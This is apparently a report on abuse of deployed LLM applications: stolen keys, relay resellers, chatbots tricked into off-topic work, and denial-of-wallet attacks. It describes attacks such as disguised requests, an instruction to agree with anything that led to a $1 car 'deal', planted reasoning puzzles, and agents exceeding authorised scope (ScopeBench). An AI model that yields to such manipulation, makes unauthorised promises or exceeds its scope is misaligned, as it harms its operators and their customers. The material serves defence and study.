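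Buyers also take a risk, because a relay has to handle each request in readable form to pass it on. Its operator can keep the prompts, along with any program code, contracts or customer records in them. SOCRadar claims that operators log everything and make most of their money by selling the logs for fraud or model training. It points to published collections of Claude's reasoning that appear to come from such logs, but these don't fully support the claim, and outsiders cannot see how many relays keep records. Even so, the operator's ability to keep them makes a relay unsafe for confidential work. If a contractor working on the shop's software used one to save money, customers' orders could reach an unknown operator without anyone attacking the shop.

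The operator can also substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, tested 17 of these services, and SOCRadar reports that nearly half of the calls went to a different model. Accuracy on medical questions fell from about 84% with Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash to roughly 37% through the resellers. Eleven of the services ran on one-api or new-api, open-source programs that companies also use to spread requests over several keys, so banning the software would hurt legitimate users too.

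### Protecting keys and endpoints

Developers still ignore the rule that a key belongs on the server. Cyble, a threat-intelligence company, found ChatGPT API keys in the JavaScript that live websites send to every visitor's browser. Moving the key to the server closes that leak, but other software can still call the server's endpoint, and developers' tools can also leak keys. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports on security company Apiiro's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves the command, including any password or key in it, to a settings file. Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public GitHub projects. About 2% of the projects exposed a sensitive secret, and keys for AI models were among the most common kinds.

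Leak scanners search code for text that looks like a secret, such as a provider's standard prefix followed by a long random string. According to Apiiro, they often miss a password typed into a command, because it looks like any other word. API keys usually have a recognisable format, so scanning probably protects the shop's model budget better than its order database, whose password needn't follow any format.

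Finding a leaked key also helps little unless someone revokes it quickly. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Hijacking Access to Cloud-based AI Models With Exposed Keys* describes a test in which Entro Labs, a security firm, published working Amazon keys on GitHub and other sites, and attackers began to abuse them in under 19 minutes. Deleting the key from the code does not help, because GitHub projects keep old versions. Help Net Security reports a test in which the security company GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated project and set an ARTEX agent to examine it. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, and it recovered one key that had been deleted in the next revision. The model declined to use the credentials, so the experiment measured only discovery. A scan that blocks a key before publication removes the need for quick revocation, for the kinds of secret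 it can recognise.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from leaks that scans miss. Unit 42 advises replacing permanent keys with ones that soon expire, so that an old copy in a code archive no longer works. Even a credential that lasted one hour would have cost its owner about $125,000 at the rate of the Jet Night case, and an intruder who controls the machine or account that issues credentials can keep requesting new ones. Unit 42 therefore also recommends network restrictions that make a key work only from the company's own systems. This stops a relay elsewhere from using the key, but not an intruder inside those systems.

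A company that runs a model server or gateway should require a valid credential for every request. Cohen and Fogel say that this eliminates opportunistic attacks of the marketplace type, which seems right for servers not meant for public use. But the shop's endpoint has to serve anyone who opens an account. Requiring users to sign in lets the server count requests per account, but a reseller can open many accounts, and the shop would have to notice that they behave alike.

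Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends gateways because they take the provider's keys out of individual programs and let a company monitor all its model traffic in one place. But they also put the keys in one place for attackers. In August, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a company's exposed gateway running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source product. An attacker who can run commands on such a gateway may get the provider keys, the database connection details and the rules on who may use what. A compromised gateway can therefore expose a company's data as well as run up its model bill. Storing the database credentials elsewhere would at least keep an attacker who steals the provider keys from getting into the database too.

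A spending cap limits the loss whichever route the attacker took. Willison wants his applications to stop as soon as they reach a sum he has set, and he complained in July that providers needed to get much better at offering strict caps for each key. OpenAI's hard limit works roughly this way, and it cuts off honest customers too. But a cap on one key does not constrain an intruder who can make more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one group that tried this and quickly ran up more than $100,000, and on another that kept creating and deleting service accounts to get past rate limits. The cap therefore has to cover the whole account, and the application's credentials must not have permission to raise it.

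## Off-purpose use: answering on any topic

Off-purpose use is the use of an application's model for tasks outside its scope, whether or not they are harmful. For example, the shop instructs its assistant to answer only questions about orders. Unlike a thief with a stolen key, a visitor in the chat window is subject to that instruction, but he may need no skill to get past it. If he asks for a school essay, the assistant may write one.

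### Why a narrow assistant is still a general model

The shop rents a model that the provider trained on a vast range of text and then trained further to help with whatever people ask. The shop needs that breadth because customers misspell words, switch languages and describe a missing parcel in ways nobody could list in advance. That breadth also lets the model write a sonnet or a computer program. The system prompt adds a few sentences to the model's input but leaves the model itself unchanged, so the model keeps every ability the provider gave it.

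A developer might add a keyword filter, ordinary code that rejects any message containing a listed word. If the shop blocks "Python", a visitor who wants a Python program can describe it without naming the language. The filter also rejects a customer who mentions that a missing parcel contains a Python textbook, and a longer list would block more customers along with more freeloaders.

The system prompt is more flexible, since the model responds to what a question means. But the model must then judge what counts as an order question. The shop should probably answer a customer who asks how to wash the jumper she has just bought, but probably not one who asks what to cook while she waits for it. A visitor can exploit this vagueness by presenting an unrelated request as a question about an order. The security specialist Nik Kale calls the system prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism"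 in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article in the trade publication CIO.com.

### Amazon, Chipotle and McDonald's

Many stories of companies' chatbots working as free general assistants have only a screenshot as evidence. Amazon's customer service bot is the best-supported recent case because reporters reproduced the behavior. Social media users had shown it writing code to output the Fibonacci numbers, a standard programming exercise, and giving a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CIO.com got similar results in April 2026.

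The business magazine Fast Company reports that answers from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, got worse between late 2025 and early 2026. In one case Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, then produced a detailed list of places to get dangerous chemicals. In another it described ways for minors to buy alcohol illegally. Reddit users claimed that Rufus ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter, and that they could persuade it to drop its shopping role. Their account of the filter is unconfirmed, but it would explain how Rufus could refuse a harmless request for clothes and answer a dangerous one.

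An older case is also well documented. In late 2023, software engineer Chris White asked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to write some Python, and it did. According to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, other people then flooded the site with their own requests, and the dealership shut the chatbot down.

The evidence about the restaurant chain Chipotle is harder to weigh. In March 2026 a viral post appeared to show its chatbot, Pepper, writing code. Chipotle's communications manager told CIO.com that someone had faked the image and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use, and the apparent author of the post did not reply to the reporters. Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app demand* (2025) had listed Pepper among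 the company's uses of AI. This does not contradict the denial, because a chatbot that chooses among prepared replies is also AI.

The story returned in June. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that a developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with Chipotle's server. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected the chat endpoint to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and published the result as ChipotlAI Max. Programmers would type requests into OpenCode, and Pepper would supposedly carry them out. According to the project's description, quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026), Pepper ran on Amelia, a product of the software company IPsoft, and was still live.

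ChipotlAI Max probably worked for a short time, but nobody has published an independent test of it. The two developers released code that anyone could try, and Gizmodo reports that Chipotle quickly changed Pepper to prevent a repeat, which both suggest that it worked. But a company might make that change just to keep out unwanted traffic, and Gizmodo doesn't describe a test of its own or quote Chipotle. The project's 824 GitHub stars measure interest, not whether it ran. If it did run, a generative model must have been producing Pepper's answers, and Chipotle's denial was wrong on that point even if the picture from March was fake.

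The claim about McDonald's is the weakest. In April 2026 people posted that its customer service assistant would debug Python programs, and one advised readers to stop paying for Claude. Fast Company found that the posts on Instagram all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. An anonymous denial is weak evidence by itself, but nobody has produced better evidence for the claim than that image.

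### Promises and mistakes

Fast Company discusses these cases alongside others in which a chatbot made a promise it shouldn't have or got something wrong. Keeping an assistant on topic would not have prevented most of those other failures, which are of a different kind.

After White's success in Watsonville, Chris Bakke told the dealership's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for over $76,000, and the chatbot accepted and called the deal legally binding. The dealership did not honour it. Bakke's offer was within the chatbot's scope, since a car dealer's chatbot is meant to handle questions about prices, but the chatbot lacked the authority to accept it.

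The Russian site Championat retells a similar case described by the owner of an online shop in Britain. His chatbot was meant to answer questions and had no authority to give discounts. After it had worked well for more than six months, a customer spent an hour talking to it about mathematics and percentages, then about percentage discounts on an imaginary order. The chatbot invented a 25% discount code and later raised the discount to 80%. The customer placed an £8,000 order, intending to pay a fifth of that, and threatened to sue when the owner asked him to cancel. The owner cancelled the order himself. This is one man's account, reported second-hand. If it is accurate, the customer used off-purpose conversation to get an unauthorised promise, and a strict topic limit might have stopped him when he began discussing mathematics. It would be more reliable to leave prices to the checkout software,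 which can reject any code missing from the shop's records, and to have the chatbot say that only the checkout can grant a discount.

According to the legal publisher Mondaq, a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. The airline's policy required customers to apply before travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind courts in the United States, but it rested on ordinary principles about careless statements and the people who rely on them. The customer asked an honest question within the chatbot's scope, so even a perfect topic limit would not have blocked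 the wrong answer.

### How well models keep to a scope

Researchers were measuring this before the viral posts. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), from NVIDIA, tested whether models would deflect distractors, which are off-topic turns inserted into a conversation about a particular task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo did reasonably well, and several open models did worse. Models that the researchers had trained on such conversations did clearly better than all of them, even on subjects the training had not covered. Every model, including the specially trained ones, did worse on a smaller, harder set of distractors.

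Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, ran a much larger test. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or answering questions about human resources. These prompts were more careful than many companies' are likely to be. Each set out the assistant's role, what it should and should not do, rules for resisting prompt injection, a standard reply to off-topic requests and some worked examples. The researchers then put three kinds of question to each assistant:

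- In-scope questions, 50 for each assistant. GPT-5 wrote them, and three people checked that they belonged to the assistant's job.
- Plain off-topic questions, 3,351 in all. These were factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard examination for language models.
- Disguised off-topic questions. Another model had rewritten the same MMLU questions so that they looked like part of the assistant's job but still asked for the same answer.

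A model can avoid every off-topic answer by refusing everything, so Lei and colleagues combined the results into one score:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

Here A is the percentage of in-scope questions the model accepted, and R is the percentage of off-topic questions it refused, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is zero if a model answers everything or refuses everything. The table gives the English results for all six closed models, whose makers do not release the weights, and for three of the open models. Every column except the last shows errors, so lower is better in those columns.

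| Model | In-scope questions refused | Plain off-topic questions accepted | Disguised off-topic questions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B, open) | 26.9% | 0.1% | 23.6% | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B, open) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 77.8 |
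| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B, open) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% | 53.9 |

Most of these models could identify a plain exam question as off-topic. Many failed when the question was disguised, which matters because a user who is refused once can reword the request. The best two models withstood the disguises, but Lei and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove a model is safe. Using a further transformation, which they keep secret, they got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question.

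The combined score is a poor guide for a shop because it gives equal weight to genuine customers and freeloaders. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within half a point of each other, but if 950 of a shop's next 1,000 messages were genuine, Claude would refuse about two of them and Gemini about 50, at the measured rates. Mistral had the highest score in the main comparison of open models despite refusing more than a quarter of legitimate questions, which no shop could tolerate. Real customers also write less tidily than GPT-5, so the rate of wrong refusals could be higher in service.

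A second experiment tested whether a model that has answered one off-topic question is more likely to answer another. The researchers gave each model, acting as the human resources assistant, a disguised question it was known to accept, then asked another off-topic question in the same conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% on disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% on plain ones. Mistral still refused almost all plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. An application that detects an off-topic answer should therefore start a new conversation instead of leaving the exchange in the model's input.

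The results also varied with language and with whether the model used reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only about half in Chinese. Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to find justifications for accepting off-topic questions, but their figures for the Qwen-3 family are mixed. On average, the Qwen-3 models refused 50% of plain off-topic questions with reasoning and 74% without it. Yet with reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter version's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 24% to 93%. A developer would have to test the exact model, setting and languages that the application will use.

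All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. *ScopeBench* (2026) is more recent but tests a different kind of scope. It asks agents to break into computer systems, as hired security testers do, and tells them which machines they may touch. When agents could succeed only by going beyond those machines, they did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. This pressure differs from what a shop's chatbot faces, because the agents' own task gave them a reason to exceed their scope. Still, models with almost the same ability differed considerably in how well they kept to the stated scope. That finding probably applies to chatbots too, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will stay on topic.

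### Defences and the customers they turn away

The simplest defence is a better prompt. Lei and colleagues added a short reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to the system prompt before answering. With it, Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and its refusals of legitimate ones only from 0.4% to 1.7%. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. In another version, the model first had to restate the question in its plainest form, which removes some of the disguise. This helped GPT-5 a little, reducing the share of disguised questions it accepted from 37% to about 25% while raising its refusals of legitimate ones from 1% to 1.6%.

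A developer can also put a separate classifier in front of the model. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. It reads the system prompt together with the user's message and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. The developer chooses the probability above which the application refuses. A new application has no real conversations to train the classifier on, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent system prompts and on-topic and off-topic messages for each. The classifier is small enough to check a message in about 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics chip.

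On 17,201 invented examples not seen in training, the best version of the classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse caught 97%, and 94% of its refusals were correct. Because the examples were evenly split between on-topic and off-topic, these figures imply that the classifier wrongly refuses about 1% of legitimate messages and GPT-4o about 6%.

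Because legitimate messages to the shop far outnumber off-topic ones, a difference of a few percentage points in false refusals affects many customers. Brian Levine, a security consultant quoted by CIO.com, advises companies to plan for 5% of their traffic trying to misuse the bot. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are off-topic, the instruction would stop about 48 of them but also turn away nearly 60 customers, so most of the people it refused would be customers. The classifier would stop nearly all 50 and turn away about ten customers.

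The classifier probably performs better on invented examples than it would on real ones. Chua and colleagues also tested it on collections of harmful requests written by other researchers, all off-topic for a narrow assistant. The version that did best on the invented data caught 83% of the requests in one collection and 74% in a set written for Singapore. A simpler version caught 99% and 86%. The researchers acknowledge that conversations with several turns are also difficult. "And how about the blue one?" can be a reasonable question about an order, but nobody could tell that from the message alone.

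Checking the answer as well as the question would help catch disguised requests. A visitor can make a request for a program look like a query about a parcel, but the reply will still contain a program. *Fence* (2026) trains a small model for each application to compare both the user's question and the application's answer with a written definition of the permitted topics. In its experiments, these small models did better than simple prompts to a large one. The check adds a delay because the application has to hold back each answer until it is complete.

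Some developers can change the model itself. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained models to accept certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to refuse everything else. They worked mostly with small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested each model on tasks it had been trained to refuse and on other off-purpose tasks it had never seen, since no developer can anticipate everything visitors will ask for.

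Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, shows the model many off-topic requests, each followed by the words "I cannot answer that." It worked best when those requests were varied. When they were not, a method called Circuit Breakers did better. Let r(x) stand for the model's internal activations on a request x before training and r′(x) for the activations after it. The training makes

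a · ‖r′(x) − r(x)‖² for in-scope requests and b · max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))) for off-topic ones

as small as possible, where a and b are weights that change during training. The first quantity keeps the model's processing of in-scope requests as it was. The second is smallest when the new activations on an off-topic request have nothing in common with the old ones, and the model then cannot produce its usual answer.

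| Permitted tasks | Method | In-scope requests refused | Unseen off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and text generation | System prompt only | 10% | 42% |
| Classification and text generation | Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% |
| Mathematics and programming | System prompt only | 16% | 28% |
| Mathematics and programming | Circuit Breakers | 16% | 96% |

Circuit Breakers stopped far more off-topic requests without increasing refusals of legitimate ones. Refusing between a tenth and a sixth of legitimate requests would still be too much for a shop, though larger models may need to refuse fewer. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, so a developer who rents a closed model cannot use it.

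Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommends replacing the large model with a small one that specialises in the company's business, though she told CIO.com that this is the most expensive option. A freeloader gets less from a weak model, but a small model still needs training or a classifier to keep it on topic. In tests by Lei and colleagues, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 accepted 81% of plain off-topic questions, while the 235-billion-parameter version accepted less than 1%.

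Fixed answers are the firmest limit on topic. The application uses the language model only to recognise what the customer wants, and ordinary code then sends a prewritten reply with the order number and delivery date filled in. An attacker may trick the model into choosing the wrong reply, but he can't use it to get an essay, because nothing the model writes reaches him. The assistant also can't help with questions for which nobody prepared an answer, though this may matter little to a shop that only tells people where their parcels are.

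### Whether to ignore freeloaders

Since every defence turns away some customers or costs money, a company might reasonably do nothing. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a commentary published the day after CIO.com's article, argues that off-purpose requests may be rare and their cost bearable, and that a company would do better to concentrate on serving its customers well. In its example, a diner has booked a restaurant table for twelve, and seven of the guests have dietary restrictions. The diner pastes in all the details and asks for suitable dishes from the whole menu. A generative chatbot could answer this unusually well and win the restaurant loyal customers, but a cap on answer length or an overcautious topic filter might block such a long, complicated question. A major drawback, the commentary adds, is that chatbots make things up. For a guest with a rare allergy, an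 invented ingredient list would be much worse than a refusal.

Other experts quoted by CIO.com give the argument some support. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people will bother, since they can use ChatGPT for free. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner says that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Kale replies that free accounts soon reach their limits on complex work, and he estimates that a programming request uses about ten times as many tokens as a question about an order. The case for doing nothing is convincing when a visitor occasionally asks for a recipe. Even a 2,000-token program costs 2 cents at the shop's prices, less than the shop would lose by annoying a customer.

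Doing nothing is harder to defend when the answers are dangerous. Rufus reportedly explained where to get dangerous chemicals, which is more serious than the few stray coding and recipe requests the commentary covers. The provider's safety rules should block such an answer, but if they fail, a working topic limit gives the company a second chance to stop it. A list of chemical suppliers is off-topic for a clothing shop, whether or not anyone recognises it as dangerous. Without the topic limit, an answer that gets past the safety rules appears in the company's own chat window under its name.

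Resale also lets many people freeload on a company's chatbot at once. Relay operators already pass paying customers' requests through unprotected support bots. ChipotlAI Max was free, but it shows how one person's discovery can become a tool that anyone can use. According to Gizmodo, Dezendorf's project page also gave instructions for doing the same to the chatbots of other large companies, including Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. The company running the chatbot pays for each of these requests, even though the people sending them will never be its customers.

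Companies may have little legal recourse against off-purpose use. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo, doubts that using a public chatbot for other purposes amounts to criminal hacking, and compares it to taking too many free samples of cheese. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, thinks a company might sue for breach of its terms of use but would find its losses hard to quantify. She sees more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation to others to copy the project, because it is evidence of intent.

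St-Maurice doubts the numbers but worries about what a successful off-topic request reveals. He suggests that a stranger who gets a chatbot to write code may wonder what else it will do. How much that should worry a company depends on how it built the application. A recipe from the invented shop's assistant is a bad sign, because the system prompt that failed to prevent it is also the only thing stopping a visitor from looking up a neighbour's order. If the lookup function checked who was asking, the recipe would not indicate whether the orders were safe. A company that has enforced its data limit in software, capped each visitor's use and screened answers for dangerous content can tolerate the occasional recipe.

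## Unlimited queries: cost and repeated attempts

Generating one recipe costs the shop half a cent, but a visitor who can send unlimited queries can run up a large bill. Each query also gives him another chance to get past a safeguard that usually works. A limit on query volume therefore protects the developer's budget and indirectly helps enforce the limits on topic and data.

### What a flood of requests costs

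The basic calculation is

cost = number of requests × tokens per request × price per token.

In April 2026, Nik Kale estimated that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens and a simple programming task more than 2,000 (CIO.com, quoted by SoylentNews). At the shop's price of $10 per million tokens, the programming task costs 2 cents. A visitor who sends 30 of them an hour around the clock makes 720 requests a day and costs the shop $14.40. The same visitor using 1,000 accounts would cost it $14,400 a day without any account exceeding its allowance.

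Even a perfect topic limit would only reduce this bill. If the same accounts asked only about parcels, at 0.3 cents a question, their questions would still cost $2,160 a day. Refusals also cost money, because the model has to process a request before refusing it.

In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone runs up the victim's usage bill until the service becomes unaffordable or the victim shuts it off. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) credits the formal definition to research on serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's program on demand and charges for each use. A flood of traffic can overwhelm a fixed-size server, which stops the spending, but a pay-as-you-go service can keep answering while the bill grows. OWASP accordingly lists denial of wallet under unbounded consumption.

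The large losses in the LLMjacking cases came from thieves who wanted to use the model's answers or sell them. Large bills can also arise without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 frameworks for building agents (programs in which a model calls tools repeatedly to complete a task). An agent that keeps retrying a failed step at a few cents a time can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan searched public reports for overruns, so the collection cannot show how common they are, but it does give companies a reason to set a budget even if they don't expect an attack.

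### Long conversations, hidden reasoning and tool loops

A cap on requests controls the bill only if every request costs about the same. The shop's cap already fails against very long messages, and a long conversation can be expensive even when each message is short, because the application usually sends the earlier turns again with every new one. If each request would take P tokens on its own and leaves T tokens of history behind, N requests in one conversation take

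N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 tokens.

With P at 300 and T at 200, thirty questions in one conversation use 96,000 tokens and cost 96 cents, compared with 9 cents for thirty separate questions. Providers may charge less for repeated input that they have stored, but the input still grows roughly with the square of the number of messages.

*Let's burn some Tokens!*, a post on a developer's blog, argues that someone could run up a large bill using only requests that a thorough customer might make. A filter for prompt injection would not block these requests. The post puts the cost at several dollars a conversation on expensive models, but gives no measurements.

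Providers also bill for a model's reasoning, even when they hide it from the user. The amount of reasoning varies with the request, and a short question can lead to thousands of tokens. Attacks that exploit such variation are older than reasoning models. In 2020 researchers introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use far more time or energy than ordinary inputs of the same size. With a text of 50 characters, they raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds. They proposed measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use and cutting off any computation that uses far more.

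In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models. The attacker need not send the compute-heavy requests himself. He places a long but harmless puzzle in a webpage or document that an application will retrieve, and the model works through the puzzle before answering an honest user's question. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens on two sets of factual questions, FreshQA and SQuAD.

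| Model | FreshQA, normal | FreshQA, attacked | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 160 | 7,440 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 160 | 6,120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 220 | 4,450 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 150 | 2,940 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 140 | 2,870 |

For o1, the increases are about 13-fold and 46-fold. The second is so high mainly because the normal questions needed very little reasoning. At the shop's price, the attacked answers on both sets would cost about 7 cents. Accuracy changed little (o1 answered 91% of the FreshQA questions correctly under normal conditions and 95% under attack), so users would have had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

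Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read. Reasoning rose by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code, while the programs the agents wrote still passed all their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. On normal FreshQA questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. In a later revision, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack and Claude 3.7 used 1,710, but this comparison is weaker because a newer model may also reason longer about ordinary questions.

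A cap on each user does little against this attack, since the expensive requests come from honest users. If someone planted such a puzzle in one of the shop's delivery notes, the customer waiting for the parcel would use up her own allowance.

A customer can also force long reasoning directly. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that do this. Across ten models, the prompts produced 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests. At the shop's price, each prompt would cost 19 cents, or $5.63 an hour for a visitor who stayed within the message cap. The effect seems to depend on where the text appears, because the same method hardly increased o1's reasoning when Kumar and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their attack on retrieved text.

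When users pay a flat subscription, the provider bears this cost, and other users may get slower service. Liu and colleagues simulated a service in which 10% of the traffic was malicious and no response could exceed 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack on a real server of their own, which ran a model on 16 processors. As few as five requests a minute, half the commercial limit of ten that is common, could make responses up to 100 times slower and reduce throughput to as little as 1% of normal. A large provider has far more than 16 processors, so the result is most worrying for a company that runs its own model.

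Agents add to the cost because one instruction from the user can lead to dozens of requests to the model, each carrying the results of earlier tool calls. Zhang and colleagues studied agents connected to a malicious outside service that returned plausible but bloated results and prompted the agent to make more calls. The agent's software sent everything back to the model at each step. Among the sessions they could price, the 69 attacked ones cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while none of the nine normal ones cost more than 2.5 cents. Their most dramatic figure, a session with 14,293 times as much total input as first input, is less useful, partly because the user's opening request was only two to ten tokens long. A coding tool that calls other companies' services may be exposed to this attack, but the invented shop's assistant isn't, since its only tool is the shop's own order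 lookup.

### Why a rare failure becomes likely

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p whenever someone tries to get past it, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another. The probability that it holds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability that it fails at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 tries and to one that fails once in 10,000.

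| Attempts | Time needed at 30 an hour | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One hour | 3% | 0.3% |
| 720 | One day | 51% | 7% |
| 5,040 | One week | 99% | 40% |
| 30,000 | One hour with 1,000 accounts | Almost 100% | 95% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p, so making the safeguard ten times as reliable helps about as much as allowing a tenth of the attempts. A rate limit slows an account's attempts without reducing how many it can make over its lifetime. With the shop's hourly cap, an attack that a script could finish in minutes takes days, which helps only if somebody notices in the meantime.

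Some safeguards fail much more often than once in 1,000 tries. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary injections succeeded up to 2% of the time against most of the models they tested. At a 2% success rate, thirty independent attempts would have about a 45% chance of at least one success.

The formula applies only to a safeguard that can fail by chance. If the shop's lookup function returned only the signed-in customer's orders, p would be zero for any attempt to talk the assistant into fetching another customer's orders, and repeating the attempt would not make success more likely.

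Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can greatly overstate the danger from a script that repeats one line of attack. Suppose the safeguard never fails against 99 out of 100 lines of attack and fails a tenth of the time against the remaining one. Its average failure rate is still one in 1,000. An attacker who picks one line at random and tries it 720 times has about a 1% chance of success, because he has probably picked one that never works. If he instead picks a line at random for each attempt, his chance is 51%, as in the table.

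Assuming a constant chance of success can also understate the danger from an attacker who learns. If the chance changes between attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the chance on the first attempt, p₂ on the second, and so on. An attacker who starts with a chance of one in 1,000 and doubles it after every 100 attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success after 300 attempts, compared with 693 attempts without learning. Attackers can learn from refusals, for example by working out whether the subject or only the wording triggered them.

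Li and colleagues' experiment shows that very little feedback can be enough to guide an attack. They had no access to the internals of the commercial models they attacked, and their search program used only the length of each answer to choose the next prompt. It eventually found prompts that produced extremely long answers. Getting past a refusal is a different goal, and a refusal may be less informative than an answer's length, but an attacker can use the same kind of trial and error.

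The developer can learn from failed attempts too. If the shop suspended an account after ten refusals, each account would have only about a 1% chance of getting past the one-in-1,000 safeguard, and the attacker would need about 70 accounts for a 50% chance. The shop would have to set the threshold high enough to avoid suspending honest customers whom the assistant had wrongly refused, and attempts that the model failed to recognise would not count towards it.

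### Budgets in tokens

The shop could replace its cap of 30 messages an hour with one of 9,000 tokens an hour. This would still allow 30 ordinary questions, but only four programs of 2,000 tokens each. It would limit the cost of 1,000 accounts to $2,160 a day, down from the $14,400 they could run up by requesting such programs under the message cap. A customer with a long, complicated problem might run out of tokens early, so the shop would need a way to extend her allowance.

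A token budget is harder to enforce than a message count because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Khan's solution sets aside a cautious estimate before each request, refuses the request if too little money remains, and returns the unused part afterwards. The default estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so the system may refuse requests that the remaining budget would have covered. A closer estimate took about one to two seconds longer per request.

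Simultaneous requests can also exceed a budget. If two arrive together and the server checks the balance for both before deducting either, it may approve both when there is money for only one. In Khan's tests with several agents sharing a budget, an unprotected counter allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did.

Khan also warns that a cap on output tokens may not cover hidden reasoning. Developers can often set a reasoning effort level or a separate reasoning budget, and a low setting suits the shop because finding a parcel takes little reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the setting from the user's question alone, so that a planted document cannot raise it. The commercial detectors they tried did not flag the planted puzzles. Rewriting the retrieved text reduced the extra reasoning but also lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% or less on the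 task they tested.

A timeout limits how long a request can run, but the provider may still charge for what the model wrote before the cut-off. Khan notes that an interrupted answer may arrive without the provider's final usage figures, which would make the shop's own count too low.

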